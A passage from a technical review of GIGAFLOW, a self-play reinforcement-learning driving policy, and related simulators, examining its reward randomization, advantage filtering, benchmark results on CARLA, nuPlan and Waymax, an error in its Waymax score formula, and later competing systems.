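Suppose a driver at 10 m/s can push ahead of another car, which raises its chance of earning a goal reward of 1 by 10 percentage points. A collision at that speed costs w + 1. For a driver with a collision weight of 3, the penalty is 4, so pushing ahead pays only if it adds less than 0.1/4 = 2.5% to the risk of a crash. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty is 1.2 and the driver can accept up to 8.3%. (This ignores any later rewards that a crash would forfeit.)

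The contrast is larger at low speed. At 2 m/s the two penalties are 3.2 and 0.4, and the break-even risks are 3.1% and 25%. A driver with a low weight therefore risks a much smaller penalty by nudging into a slow queue than by cutting in at speed.

Randomising the reward weights produces varied behaviour because the network is conditioned on them. Without that input, the network would do best to act on the average reward over all drivers. The average collision penalty at 10 m/s is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so every driver would accept the same 4% risk.

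Anyone using the trained policy can choose its driving style by setting the weights, without retraining. For a long test of safe driving, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the weights for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights to their maximum values. They also suggest tuning the weights until the policy drives as much like an ideal recorded driver as possible. The deployed car could then drive calmly even if training stayed chaotic.

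To see which weights matter most, the researchers ran 200 random settings on nuPlan scenes, grouped the resulting paths by similarity, and looked for the weight that best predicted the group. They then fixed that weight and repeated the search. The first six weights they found were the preferred position in the lane, the goal radius, the weight on staying centred, the weight on comfort, and the two lane-direction weights. For instance, a driver that preferred the right side of its lane tended to choose the left lane, where it was farther from the road's edge. A driver with a small goal radius changed lanes to get close enough to its waypoint.

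The collision and red-light weights are missing from that list. Perhaps they matter only in close encounters, which are rare in ordinary city scenes. Still, their absence means that much of the visible variety in GIGAFLOW's traffic is in where cars drive, and the analysis gives little evidence of how much the drivers differ when two of them try to enter the same gap.

Variety also has drawbacks. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calls reward conditioning a compelling way to prepare a policy for unfamiliar traffic, but notes that it took an enormous amount of training and that someone still has to choose the reward ranges. Designers therefore need to find a good distribution of rewards instead of a single good reward.

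### Vehicles and traffic lights

The simulator draws each road user's length from 0.8 to 7 m and its width from 0.8 to 3 m, with the width never exceeding the length. The smallest rectangles have roughly the footprint of a pedestrian but move by the same equations as a car, so a "pedestrian" here is a very small, manoeuvrable vehicle rather than a model of how people walk.

Responsiveness to throttle and steering varies between 0.8 and 1.25 times the standard value. Top speed ranges from about 13 to 30 m/s, and maximum forward acceleration from about 1.7 to 3.75 m/s². Each driver observes these properties of its own vehicle and adapts to them. In one test where an obstacle blocked the road, a narrow vehicle squeezed past, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn.

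The simulator also adds noise to the vehicles' movements, so that the same action does not always have quite the same result.

Traffic lights vary even more. Each has its own random timing, with red lasting 0.3 to 10 seconds, yellow 1.5 to 2.25 and green 1 to 10. Because the lights are not coordinated, two crossing roads can both have green, and a driver that relied on a green light to keep cross traffic away would soon crash. The simulator also removes 20% of individual lights and 20% of groups of lights, such as all those at one junction, and switches off every light in 20% of episodes. Of the remaining lights, 5% stay green permanently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say this randomization helped on nuPlan, where the recorded light colours often contain errors.

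Discounting can make it worthwhile to run a long red light, because waiting delays later rewards and so reduces their value. Suppose a driver at a red light expects rewards worth 2 from the rest of its trip. Waiting ten seconds takes 33 steps and reduces those rewards by about 3%, or 0.065. Waiting a minute takes 200 steps and reduces them by 18%, or 0.36. A driver with a red-light weight of 0.2 would therefore do better to wait out the ten-second light but to run the one-minute light if the road were clear. With red phases of ten seconds or less, drivers with a substantial weight never gain by running a light.

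The trained policy nevertheless waits at much longer red lights in the benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive. Without memory, a driver that has waited a minute receives the same observation as one that has just stopped, so it cannot tell that the light is unusually slow.

### Deliberately degraded drivers

Drivers with randomly weighted rewards still pursue those rewards as well as the network can, but real traffic also includes distracted drivers. To imitate them, the simulator makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally stop receiving information about other vehicles. It also makes up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments and then drive on as normal.

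Between these lapses, the same policy controls the degraded drivers, and they have no information about their own condition. Other drivers cannot identify them in advance, so they have to keep enough distance from everyone.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues leave the degraded drivers' own trajectories out of the training data. This makes sense because a driver learns nothing useful about its choices from hitting a car missing from its observation, and the policy doesn't choose the forced braking. The other drivers still learn from what the degraded drivers do. A normal driver that follows too closely and hits a suddenly braking car receives the full collision penalty.

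Still, a convention can survive lapses at this rate. In the one-lane gap from the previous section, the convention might be that the right car goes and the left car yields. If 5% of left cars fail to see the other car and go anyway, the right car averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 by going and −0.95 by yielding. Going is better until one in six left cars makes this mistake. On a real road the right car could also watch the other car and brake, so it would still learn from the lapses to be careful, but it would not learn what to do in a town where the left car normally goes first.

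### What "no explicit adversary" means here

GIGAFLOW makes its traffic difficult with reckless drivers, blind drivers, faulty lights and cars that stop without warning. But it has no mechanism that looks for the policy's weaknesses and makes the situations that expose them more frequent.

The adversary in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* makes a manoeuvre more likely the more it lowers the tested driver's return. In GIGAFLOW, the chance that a degraded car brakes does not depend on how much harm the braking does. If the policy copes well with sudden braking but badly with cars that swerve out of side streets, the simulator keeps producing both at the same rates as before. No set of reward weights rewards a driver for crashing. The most reckless driver possible has a collision weight of 0, which only means that it loses nothing by touching another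 car while standing still.

Ordinary self-play exposes some of the policy's weaknesses. If the policy yields too readily, drivers with low collision weights can get ahead by forcing their way in, and they will learn to do it. But this exposes only the weaknesses that help another driver get somewhere faster, so other flaws may persist for a long time.

The *CounterPlay* driver's timeouts persisted in this way, and further practice mostly reproduced them. *CounterPlay* addresses them with a targeted search that still needs no adversary. After a failure, the system uses the critic's values to choose an earlier moment and retries the task from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the driver finishes the task safely without causing a new or earlier accident for any other vehicle. The retry must then succeed again under fresh randomness before the system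 trains the driver to imitate it in its default style. This process used 1 billion transitions, 1% of the original training, and fixed a substantial fraction of the timeouts. Continued self-play with the same budget did not achieve the same balance between safety and finishing the task.

### Advantage filtering

Most driving is uneventful, which makes training less efficient as the policy improves. On a straight road between junctions, the critic can predict the return almost perfectly, so the advantage of each action is close to zero. These transitions have almost no effect on the policy, but processing each one takes as much compute as processing a near miss.

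GIGAFLOW discards such transitions before the learning step. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The drivers act for 128 steps under the current policy.
2. The system estimates the advantage of every transition.
3. It finds the largest advantage in the batch, ignoring signs, and uses it to update a running average: M becomes 0.25 × (the new maximum) + 0.75 × (the old M). In the first round, M is simply the maximum.
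4. It sets the threshold at 1% of M.
5. It drops every transition whose advantage, ignoring its sign, is below the threshold. PPO then trains on the rest.

Suppose M is 4 and the largest advantage in a new batch is 6. M rises to 4.5, and the threshold is 0.045. In the junction example from the first section, creeping forward had an advantage of +0.04, so the system would drop that transition. It would keep the decision to pull out in front of the van, which had an advantage of −0.60. The threshold changes with M, so it works whatever the scale of the rewards.

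The filter removes about 80% of transitions on average, and more than 90% early in training. This raises throughput 2.3-fold, from 0.53 to 1.2 million transitions per second. The gain is smaller than the fivefold reduction in data because the simulator still has to produce every transition before the filter can discard it. If learning time is proportional to the amount of data, these figures imply that learning took up about 70% of the total time before filtering was added.

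Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expected the filter only to speed up training. In ablations, which are training runs with one feature removed, they gave versions with and without the filter 660 GPU-hours each, about a third of the full budget. But without the filter, performance levelled off substantially lower on one set of CARLA routes, and in self-play tests the policy failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time. The filtered version gets through more driving in the same number of hours, which could explain part of the difference, but a policy that has levelled off is unlikely to catch up by training for longer. The researchers suggest that the filter helps by concentrating learning on rare events, where an action turned out measurably better or worse than expected.

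The filter is the closest thing in GIGAFLOW to a search for weaknesses, because it favours moments when the outcome differed from the critic's prediction. But it only selects from experience already collected and does not make dangerous situations occur more often.

Other ablations removed the noise in vehicle movements, the variation in handling, the random reward weights, or the network's access to its own weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues credit the varied rewards with making the policy more robust, since each driver has to cope with hidden goals and styles. No run leaves out the degraded drivers, and none trains a single driver in traffic that does not learn. The ablations therefore help explain which parts of self-play matter, but they do not show how much of the robustness comes from many drivers learning together.

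### A trillion transitions

A full training run covers one trillion transitions, equivalent to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving, and takes just under ten days on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors. At public cloud prices, it costs less than $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total. About every 13 seconds, the system produces as many hours of driving as nuPlan's collection of human recordings contains.

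This speed depends on running 38,400 worlds in parallel, with room for 5.76 million road users. All road users share the same network, so each processor can choose actions for all of its road users in one pass. The simulator calculates map observations in advance and looks them up. It also saves only the compact state of each world and rebuilds the drivers' much larger observations when they are needed for training. The long time step of 0.3 seconds also helps, because a simulated minute takes 200 decisions instead of the 600 needed at ten steps per second.

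The total distance averages 1.6 m per transition, or about 19 km/h. This is slow, but the worlds are crowded and full of junctions, and the early drivers hardly moved. They covered only 3 million km in the first 10 billion transitions, an average of about 4 km/h.

### Which skills appear when

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy at different stages of training. At each stage, they ran 100 trials of a highway scene in which an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one, with the same policy driving all the cars. The training times below assume the system's typical rate of 4.4 billion transitions per hour.

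| Transitions | Training time | What happens at the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 80 seconds | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 10⁹ | 14 minutes | Cars drive forward, avoid collisions and sometimes change lanes, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 × 10⁹ | 1.1 hours | Cars begin to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10¹⁰ | 2.3 hours | Cars from the left lane sometimes merge |
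| 10¹¹ | 23 hours | All cars get through without an incident |

The policy needed the rest of the run to master a harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic into one without traffic lights. Early policies managed only the right turn. Later ones also completed left turns across traffic and U-turns, but the policy did not become reliable at all three until 10¹² transitions. Nine-tenths of the training took place between 10¹¹ and 10¹² transitions, so most of it went toward situations that were still difficult for a nearly finished policy.

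By the end of training, the policy could also respond to events far ahead, although it contains no separate planning module. When an obstruction appeared 156 m down the road, the driver took another route. The critic had also learned which situations were dangerous. It gave lower values to cars that took a corner too fast. Near a car doing 36 km/h, it gave lower values to a stationary vehicle in front or a faster one behind.

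Other tests varied only the behavior of a scripted car, which either kept a constant speed or did something else. The policy waited to turn left unless the oncoming car yielded. It overtook a car stopped in the road. When oncoming traffic left no room for a three-point turn, the policy drove around the block.

These scripted cars are better evidence of flexibility than the merging tests, in which every car ran the same policy and could rely on the others to merge the same way. But they appeared in only a few scenes, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues designed to illustrate what the policy can do. The order in which the skills appeared fits the idea that traffic acts as a curriculum as it improves, but does not establish it, because a driver practising in fixed traffic would presumably also learn to stay on the road before it learned to merge.

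## What GIGAFLOW's scores on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax show

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the trained policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, where other people had chosen the scenes and most of the scoring. They used the same network weights for all three and tested zero-shot, without any training on the benchmark. The policy had trained on stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's maps, so only the routes, traffic and scripted events were new there. nuPlan and Waymax use maps of real cities, which the policy had not trained on.

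In every test, the policy received the position, size and speed of nearby road users directly as data. This data is exact in CARLA, but in nuPlan and Waymax it comes from recordings and contains errors, such as wrong traffic-light colours and obstacles that appear at the last moment. The scores therefore measure decisions made with good but sometimes imperfect information, not the ability to spot a cyclist in a camera image.

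### CARLA

The strongest earlier CARLA driver was a hand-designed expert from 2023, built to train camera-based drivers. Like the GIGAFLOW driver, it uses exact positions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reran it in their own setup, so both drivers were tested in the same simulator with the same bug fix. The table gives the mean driving score over three runs and the spread between runs.

| Route set | GIGAFLOW | 2023 expert | CARLA's autopilot |
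|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 93 ± 1 | 90 ± 0 | 29 ± 0 |
| LAV | 99 ± 1 | 92 ± 9 | 9 ± 2 |
| Longest6 | 92 ± 2 | 83 ± 1 | 7 ± 1 |

The lead is clearest on Longest6, where GIGAFLOW's rate of collisions with other vehicles was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the expert. On the LAV routes, the expert's score varied a lot between runs, and its creators had reported a score of 94, so the true gap may be smaller than seven points.

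On the testing routes, GIGAFLOW hit other vehicles about as often as the expert did (0.07 against 0.06), so avoiding crashes explains little of its three-point lead. It had a lower rate of red-light violations (0.01 against 0.06) and never got permanently stuck. But it left the road on two of the three route sets, which the expert never did.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame most of the remaining infractions on CARLA itself. They attribute 33% to gridlock among CARLA's cars, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road without reacting to anyone, and 16% to stop-sign and red-light checks that they consider fuzzy. The paper does not break down the other 31%.

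### nuPlan

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested GIGAFLOW's policy on the version of nuPlan's Val14 scenarios with reactive traffic, in which IDM vehicles follow lane centre lines and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. nuPlan requires a planned path at every step, but the policy only picks the next action. The researchers therefore simulated the scene 0.3 seconds ahead, with the policy controlling every agent, and submitted the tested car's simulated path.

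GIGAFLOW scored 93.8. The best earlier result was 92.2, from Diffusion-ES, a planner that searches among paths proposed by a generative model. PDM-Hybrid, the largely rule-based planner from Dauner and colleagues, scored 92.1.

The components of the score show where the lead came from:

| Component | GIGAFLOW | Diffusion-ES | PDM-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 93.6 | 91.2 | 90.2 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
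| Safe time-to-collision | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| Comfort | 96.4 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Drivable area | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

Progress has 5 of the 16 weight points in nuPlan's average, so GIGAFLOW's 3.4-point advantage over PDM-Hybrid in progress accounts for about 1.1 points of its 1.7-point lead in the final score. The two differ in at-fault collisions by 0.3 percentage points, or about three of 1,118 scenarios. GIGAFLOW thus got further along its route at roughly equal safety, which is a real improvement but doesn't fit the description "more robust" well.

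### Waymax

The Waymax test was much larger, with 44,097 scenarios in which the other cars followed recorded human paths using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). GIGAFLOW collided in 0.43% of scenarios and also left the road in 0.43%. The best earlier policy, the behaviour-cloning baseline from *Waymax* (Gulino, Fu and colleagues, 2023), collided in 4.59% and left the road in 1.11%.

A tenfold drop in collisions is large, but the baseline was deliberately simple. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues copied its scores from the 2023 paper instead of rerunning it. They also applied a later fix to Waymax's IDM cars, so GIGAFLOW and the baseline were not tested in quite the same traffic. The human drivers' recorded paths are a more demanding comparison. They score 0.61% and 0.32% because of errors in the boxes and maps, and GIGAFLOW's scores are already at that level.

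The test did give the policy one piece of information from the human recording, by setting its first goal where the recorded driver had ended up after eight seconds. Two more goals followed further down the road.

GIGAFLOW drove 107% as far as the human over all scenarios combined, but the mean of its per-scenario distance ratios was 146%. Scenes in which the human barely moved can raise this mean sharply. If the human drives 2 m in one scene and 98 m in another, while the policy drives 6 m and 98 m, the mean ratio is 200%, although the policy drove only 4% farther in total. The 146% is therefore probably due more to many scenes with little human movement than to speeding.

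### Who judged the failures

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision on nuPlan and Waymax and assigned a cause to each.

| Benchmark | Cause, in their judgement | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car | 9 |
| nuPlan | Replayed pedestrians walking into the car while it stood still or took evasive action | 4 |
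| nuPlan | Other road users violating a traffic light | 2 |
| Waymax | Unavoidable behaviour of IDM cars, such as swerving into the tested car | 104 |
| Waymax | Scenario began with a collision already under way, usually with a pedestrian | 78 |
| Waymax | Avoidable and the policy's fault | 5 |

By this count, the policy caused none of its 15 nuPlan collisions and 5 of its 187 Waymax collisions, or about one per 8,800 Waymax scenarios. The researchers mention other contributing factors in those five, such as a car speeding up from behind.

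The policy's developers made these judgements themselves. The paper does not report an outside reviewer or a written rule for what counts as avoidable, but it comes with videos of all the infractions, so others can check the judgements. Part of the analysis is easy to believe, because no driver can avoid a collision that exists before the simulation's first step.

Whether the 104 collisions with IDM cars were "unavoidable" is harder to judge, because it depends on how early a careful driver would have noticed the problem. nuPlan's automatic rule also counts more collisions against the policy than the researchers do. The rule already excludes many crashes that other road users cause, yet GIGAFLOW's average of 98.4 for avoiding at-fault collisions means the policy lost points in 1.6% of scenarios, or about 18.

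Excusing crashes that weren't the policy's fault is reasonable when ranking planners, but less so when measuring robustness. GIGAFLOW's training includes blind and reckless drivers so that the policy learns to survive other drivers' mistakes. A driver who goes on green and hits someone running a red light is not legally at fault, but a more defensive driver might have looked first. The paper gives no breakdown by fault for the roughly 190 Waymax scenarios in which the policy left the road.

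### An error in the Waymax formula

Since Waymax has no combined score, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one up for their summary chart. Sisask and colleagues, whose own policies scored lower on both CARLA and Waymax, point out that it is not an official metric. As printed, the score is progress × success, where

progress = min(total distance driven ÷ total human distance, 1)

success = 1 − (sum over scenarios of collision × off-road) ÷ (number of scenarios)

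Here "collision" and "off-road" are 1 if that failure happened in the scenario and 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when both happened, so a policy that collided in every scenario but never left the road would score 100%.

The reported score of 99.16% cannot come from this formula. GIGAFLOW's progress is capped at 1, and at most 0.43% of scenarios can contain both failures, so the printed formula would give at least 99.57%. Counting scenarios with either failure fits much better. If the two never coincided, the failures would add up to 0.86% and the score would be 99.14%. A small overlap of around 0.02% brings it to 99.16%. The mistake is therefore almost certainly in the printed equation and not in the result. The intended version is

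success = 1 − (number of scenarios with a collision, an off-road event or both) ÷ (number of scenarios)

Comparisons with other drivers need more care because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had only separate failure rates for them. They therefore assumed full progress and no overlap between failures, which gives behaviour cloning a score of 100 − 4.59 − 1.11 = 94.30%. The paper marks these figures as upper limits, but this is only partly right, because assuming full progress can raise a driver's score while assuming no overlap can only lower it.

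GIGAFLOW would still lead behaviour cloning, which would reach only 95.41% even with the largest possible overlap between failures. The human recordings score 99.07% and would overtake GIGAFLOW if just over 0.09% of scenarios, around 40, contained both failures. The score also ignores comfort and traffic lights, and it caps progress, so driving farther than the human does not change it.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

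In a long test in the researchers' own simulator, GIGAFLOW's drivers covered over 3 million km on average before a collision or a departure from the road. At their average speed of about 20 km/h, this takes 17.5 years of continuous driving.

Each simulated world held 50 drivers, all running the same policy and all set to drive safely. The test was also gentler than training in other ways:

| Setting | Training | Long test |
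|---|---|---|
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Noise in vehicle movements | Yes | None |
| Traffic lights | Random, some missing or stuck on green | CARLA's standard system |
| Vehicle length | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| Starting positions | Random, no overlap | Random, with minimum clearance |
| Visible road users | Nearest 20 | Up to the nearest 40 |

The researchers also made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side, which encouraged the drivers to leave more room. The higher decision rate also matters, because at 20 m/s a car travels 1.3 m between decisions, compared with 6 m in training.

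For comparison, the paper gives human figures of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Dividing GIGAFLOW's distance between incidents by these figures would make it 3.6 or 120 times safer than people. The 33-fold difference between the two human figures shows how much depends on where people drive and what counts as a crash.

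The counting rules favour the humans, because minor bumps often go unreported while the simulator registers every touch, but the driving conditions favour GIGAFLOW far more. Human drivers deal with rain, blocked views, worn brakes, pedestrians, and other drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. The long test had exact positions and no pedestrian-sized road users, and every other vehicle ran a copy of the same careful driving policy. People would presumably crash much less in those conditions too.

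The test supports the narrower claim that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues base on it, that their policy can drive the traffic in a busy simulated city for a very long time without constant pile-ups. It also shows that the convention these drivers share works, but it cannot show what happens when someone on the road follows a different convention.

### Robust in which traffic

The four tests cover only part of the range from familiar copies to worst-case opponents.

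| Test | Other road users | Robustness it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Long test | Copies of the policy, all set to drive safely | With its own population |
| CARLA | Rule-based cars that react and change lanes, plus scripted emergencies | With rule-based traffic and a fixed list of dangers |
| nuPlan | IDM vehicles on lane centre lines, plus replayed pedestrians | With rule-based vehicles and pedestrians who do not react |
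| Waymax | IDM vehicles on recorded human paths | With rule-based vehicles that take human routes |

The results with rule-based traffic are good evidence of transfer, because the GIGAFLOW policy trained only with copies of itself yet coped with three kinds of programmed driver. Unlike Gulino and colleagues' reinforcement-learning policy, which trained among IDM cars, it could not have learned in training that those cars always brake. Such transfer isn't automatic, since at-fault collisions rose tenfold when the self-play policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* drove among IDM cars.

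The paper's abstract describes tests on recorded scenes "amidst human drivers", which is misleading because a formula decided when the other cars would brake or accelerate. Humans supplied the cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. Cars yield at a merge mostly by adjusting their speed, so the formula replaced the part of human behaviour where conventions matter most.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test the policy with replayed cars, though both benchmarks also offer them. For nuPlan, they argue that reactive traffic is more realistic. This choice is defensible, but it means the scores don't measure how the policy drives among cars that don't make room for it. They also did not test it with separately trained drivers or with an opponent searching for its weaknesses. The scores therefore don't show whether the policy would handle all of these conditions well.

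### The standings since 2025

GIGAFLOW set its records in February 2025, and on nuPlan it no longer holds the top place.

| System | Date | Val14 score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | February 2025 | 93.80 |
| Mosaic | April 2026 | 94.18 |
| DriveRL | September 2026 | 94.25 |
| DriveRL with search while driving | September 2026 | 94.53 |

In *Mosaic* (2026), Le Large, Steiner and colleagues run a rule-based planner and a learned one side by side. At each step, their system rejects any plan that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds and follows the better of those left. If it rejects both, the car brakes hard. Each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions, and the combined system had 16. In *DriveZero* (2026), Xiaomi's car division describes DriveRL, a reinforcement-learning policy. When search is added, DriveRL tests up to 64 possible next actions in a short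 simulation and changes its first choice only if another looks clearly better.

These differences are small, and Val14 may no longer distinguish well between good planners. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports 90.0 on the version of Val14 with replayed traffic for a textbook method that lays out a grid of possible paths and picks the one with the lowest penalty. That is only 2.8 points below PDM-Closed, a 2023 rule-based planner that chooses its path with a copy of nuPlan's scoring rules. PDM-Closed still does well among newer systems. *ExecDiffuser* (October 2026) presents a learned planner that averaged 85.62 over six nuPlan settings, against 84.49 for PDM-Closed.

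High scores on Val14 are also weak evidence of how a planner handles unusual situations. Le Large and colleagues' system scores 94.18 on Val14 but 54.10 on interPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes, and PDM-Closed drops from 92.12 to 41.23. They list no interPlan result for GIGAFLOW, whose code is not public. A higher score can also come with rougher driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) found that a planner's score and progress rose after reinforcement learning, but so did its peaks in jerk.

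GIGAFLOW scored 92 on an older set of CARLA routes, which can't be ranked directly against results on the newer, harder tests. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) criticise the older routes because the scenarios were simple, slow driving was not penalised, and a car could ignore stop signs. In the converted version, Longest6 v2, the surrounding traffic drives at up to 80 km/h, two to three times as fast as before. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), who made the conversion, warn in *CaRL* against comparing the two versions. Their reinforcement-learning policy scored 64 on the new version, and Gerstenecker and colleagues' imitation planner later reached 74.7.

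Other recent CARLA results have the same problem. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona et al., 2025) reran eight planners under the newer rules, and Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner again had the best overall driving score, 75.1. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee et al., 2026) still used the older leaderboard and improved on previous reinforcement-learning drivers by 5%, but its comparison did not include GIGAFLOW.

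Waymax has no common leaderboard for driving policies. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) reports off-road, collision and progress figures from a different simulator setup, and *CarPLAN* (2026) adds the share of trips that reach their destination. Neither uses GIGAFLOW's combined score, so there is no obvious later result to compare with its 99.16%.

DriveRL's result is the most direct evidence on whether drivers need to learn together, and it shows that a record score on Val14 doesn't require self-play. In DriveRL's standard training, only one car per scene learns, while the others follow recordings, the IDM formula or simple braking rules. It still beat GIGAFLOW on Val14. The comparison is uneven because DriveRL trained on more than 900,000 of nuPlan's own scenes and among the same kind of traffic as in the test, while GIGAFLOW trained on neither.

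Xiaomi's team also trained a self-play version, in which the policy controls some of the surrounding cars. This version did only slightly better on nuPlan. *DriveZero* attributes the small gain to the benchmark's use of IDM cars, since interacting naturally with them earns no reward. Even so, the team uses the self-play version on real roads.

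## What learning together adds in recorded street scenes

DriveRL matched a self-play policy on the Val14 benchmark with only one car learning. Recorded street scenes allow a closer comparison, because a simulator can keep a scene's map and starting positions and change only what controls the other cars. A group around New York University has built open tools for this, and each version has been much faster than the last.

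### Self-play on Waymo's scenes

Kazemkhani and colleagues built GPUDrive on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. GPUDrive places each car where it was at the start of a nine-second recording and uses the car's last recorded position as its goal. Training doesn't use what the human driver did in between. One policy drives all the cars. Each car earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and then disappears from the scene. The experiments used no penalty for collisions, which probably helps explain why the simulated drivers became so aggressive.

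After 15 hours of training on 1,000 scenes, these drivers reached 95% of their goals in those scenes. They could have reached at most about 98%, because errors in the map data make some goals unreachable, for instance by marking a car park exit as a kerb. Training time per scene fell from about two minutes with 32 scenes to about 15 seconds with 1,024, so much of what a policy learns in one street evidently carries over to others.

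*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes a longer run on 10,000 scenes in the same simulator. The network has only about 50,000 parameters and no memory. Ten times a second, it picks one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, based on what lies within 50 metres of the car. A driver earns a reward of 1 for arriving and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The run took 24 hours on one graphics processor and produced 2 billion transitions.

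The way GPUDrive arranged memory and grouped data for the network made it much slower than it could have been. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in *PufferDrive 2.0* around PufferLib, a library for fast reinforcement learning. Training to reach 80% of goals takes about four minutes in PufferDrive, compared with about two days in Nocturne, the group's first simulator.

| | GPUDrive | *Building reliable sim driving agents* | PufferDrive 2.0 |
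|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Training time, one processor | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 15 minutes |
| Transitions per second in training | About 8,000 | About 23,000 | About 300,000 |
| Goals reached in training scenes | 95% | 99.84% | "Near-perfect" |

Published speeds for GPUDrive vary widely depending on what is counted. Its peak of 2.3 million steps per second includes every road user, including parked cars. Only cars that have to go somewhere produce useful experience, and a typical scene has about 11 of them, which lowers the peak to around 200,000. Training is slower because the network also has to choose actions and learn from them. Wu and colleagues measured GPUDrive and PufferDrive in the same setup on a server-grade processor and found that GPUDrive ran at 22,000 steps per second and PufferDrive at 745,000.

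Faster simulation accounts for only part of the drop from 24 hours to 15 minutes. At 300,000 transitions per second, a 15-minute run produces about 270 million transitions, compared with 2 billion in the earlier run. The newer training method apparently also makes better use of each transition.

### New scenes, familiar drivers

The drivers from the 24-hour run did almost as well in 10,000 scenes they had not trained on. They reached 99.81% of their goals, while 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. But many of these cars start next to their goals. Without those cars, the collision rate is 0.5% and the off-road rate is 0.6%. Since each test lasts at most nine seconds, a 0.5% collision rate means roughly one collision per half hour of driving (9 seconds ÷ 0.005).

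Small failure rates per car also add up within a scene. If each of ten cars has a 1% chance of failing, at least one fails in almost 10% of scenes. In the test, at least one car failed in 9% of scenes.

Unusual roads caused many of the failures. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the worst collision rates, and large vehicles had trouble with tight corners and narrow entries. Other collisions happened at crowded junctions where one car had to let another pass. Distant goals also caused problems, because drivers short of time tried to squeeze through.

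The researchers also took 13 scenes that the policy had solved perfectly and moved the goals to points behind the cars. Success fell from 100% to 53.5%, then returned to 100% after fifteen minutes of extra training on those 13 scenes. This shows how quickly the policy can learn a new manoeuvre, but not whether it could perform that manoeuvre in other scenes.

Results from PufferDrive are similar. Cornelisse and colleagues used it to train a pure self-play policy for 20 billion transitions. In 10,000 unseen scenes, 1.0% of its drivers collided and 0.2% left the road.

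The streets in all these tests were new to the policy, but every car still ran that same policy, so the results are only weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar drivers.

### Recorded places and recorded behaviour

A training method can take maps, starting positions and goals from a recording without using the recorded driving behaviour. This helps in practice because a map and a list of positions are much cheaper to collect than good examples of human driving.

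| Training | Maps | Starting positions and goals | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Variants of CARLA towns | Random | Copies of the policy |
| Wu and colleagues | Recorded cities and CARLA towns | Random | Copies of the policy and rule-based road users |
| GPUDrive and PufferDrive on Waymo scenes | Recorded | Recorded | Copies of the policy |
| DriveRL, standard version | Recorded | Recorded | Replays, IDM cars and a few cars that brake suddenly |
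| Single learner in Cornelisse and colleagues | Recorded | Recorded | Replays |

Recorded positions still carry some information about how people drive. Cars usually start on the correct side of the road, facing the right way, with a goal further along that side. A self-play policy trained on such scenes therefore gets a strong hint about which side to use, even though its reward has no term for the side of the road.

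Goals can even reveal which car went first. Suppose two cars reach a junction together and one waits until the recording ends. Its goal is its last recorded position, which is before the junction, so the policy can reach the goal without crossing. The policy therefore doesn't need to determine which car should yield. If the waiting car moved less than two metres, the policy does not control it at all under GPUDrive's default setting.

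Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the map. Their simulator, TerraZero, places the cars and their goals at random, then adds obstacles such as construction zones and clusters of crashed vehicles. They report that a policy trained this way was the first fully learned one to lead both Val14 and interPlan, so a high score evidently doesn't require recorded starting positions.

### Four possible causes of robustness

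Self-play changes several things at once. The other cars react to the policy and improve during training. Every car in the scene produces experience, which gives the policy more to learn from. Designers often also train in a wide range of scenes and add random disturbances. Any of these could make the policy more robust, and few experiments change just one.

| Possible cause | Comparison | What else differs or limits it |
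|---|---|---|
| Reactive partners | Cornelisse and colleagues: one learner among replays, or self-play | How many cars per scene produce experience |
| Reactive partners | *DriveZero*: DriveRL with and without self-play | Number of learners, parallel scenes and updates |
| Amount of experience | Jaeger and colleagues: 10 million or 300 million samples | Size of the training batches |
| Amount of experience | *CounterPlay*: 1 billion extra transitions after 100 billion | Only 1% more experience |
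| Variety of scenes | Cornelisse and colleagues: 10 to 50,000 training scenes | Maps, positions and goals all vary together |
| Randomisation | *DriveZero*: self-play with and without disturbances | The benchmark contains few such disturbances |

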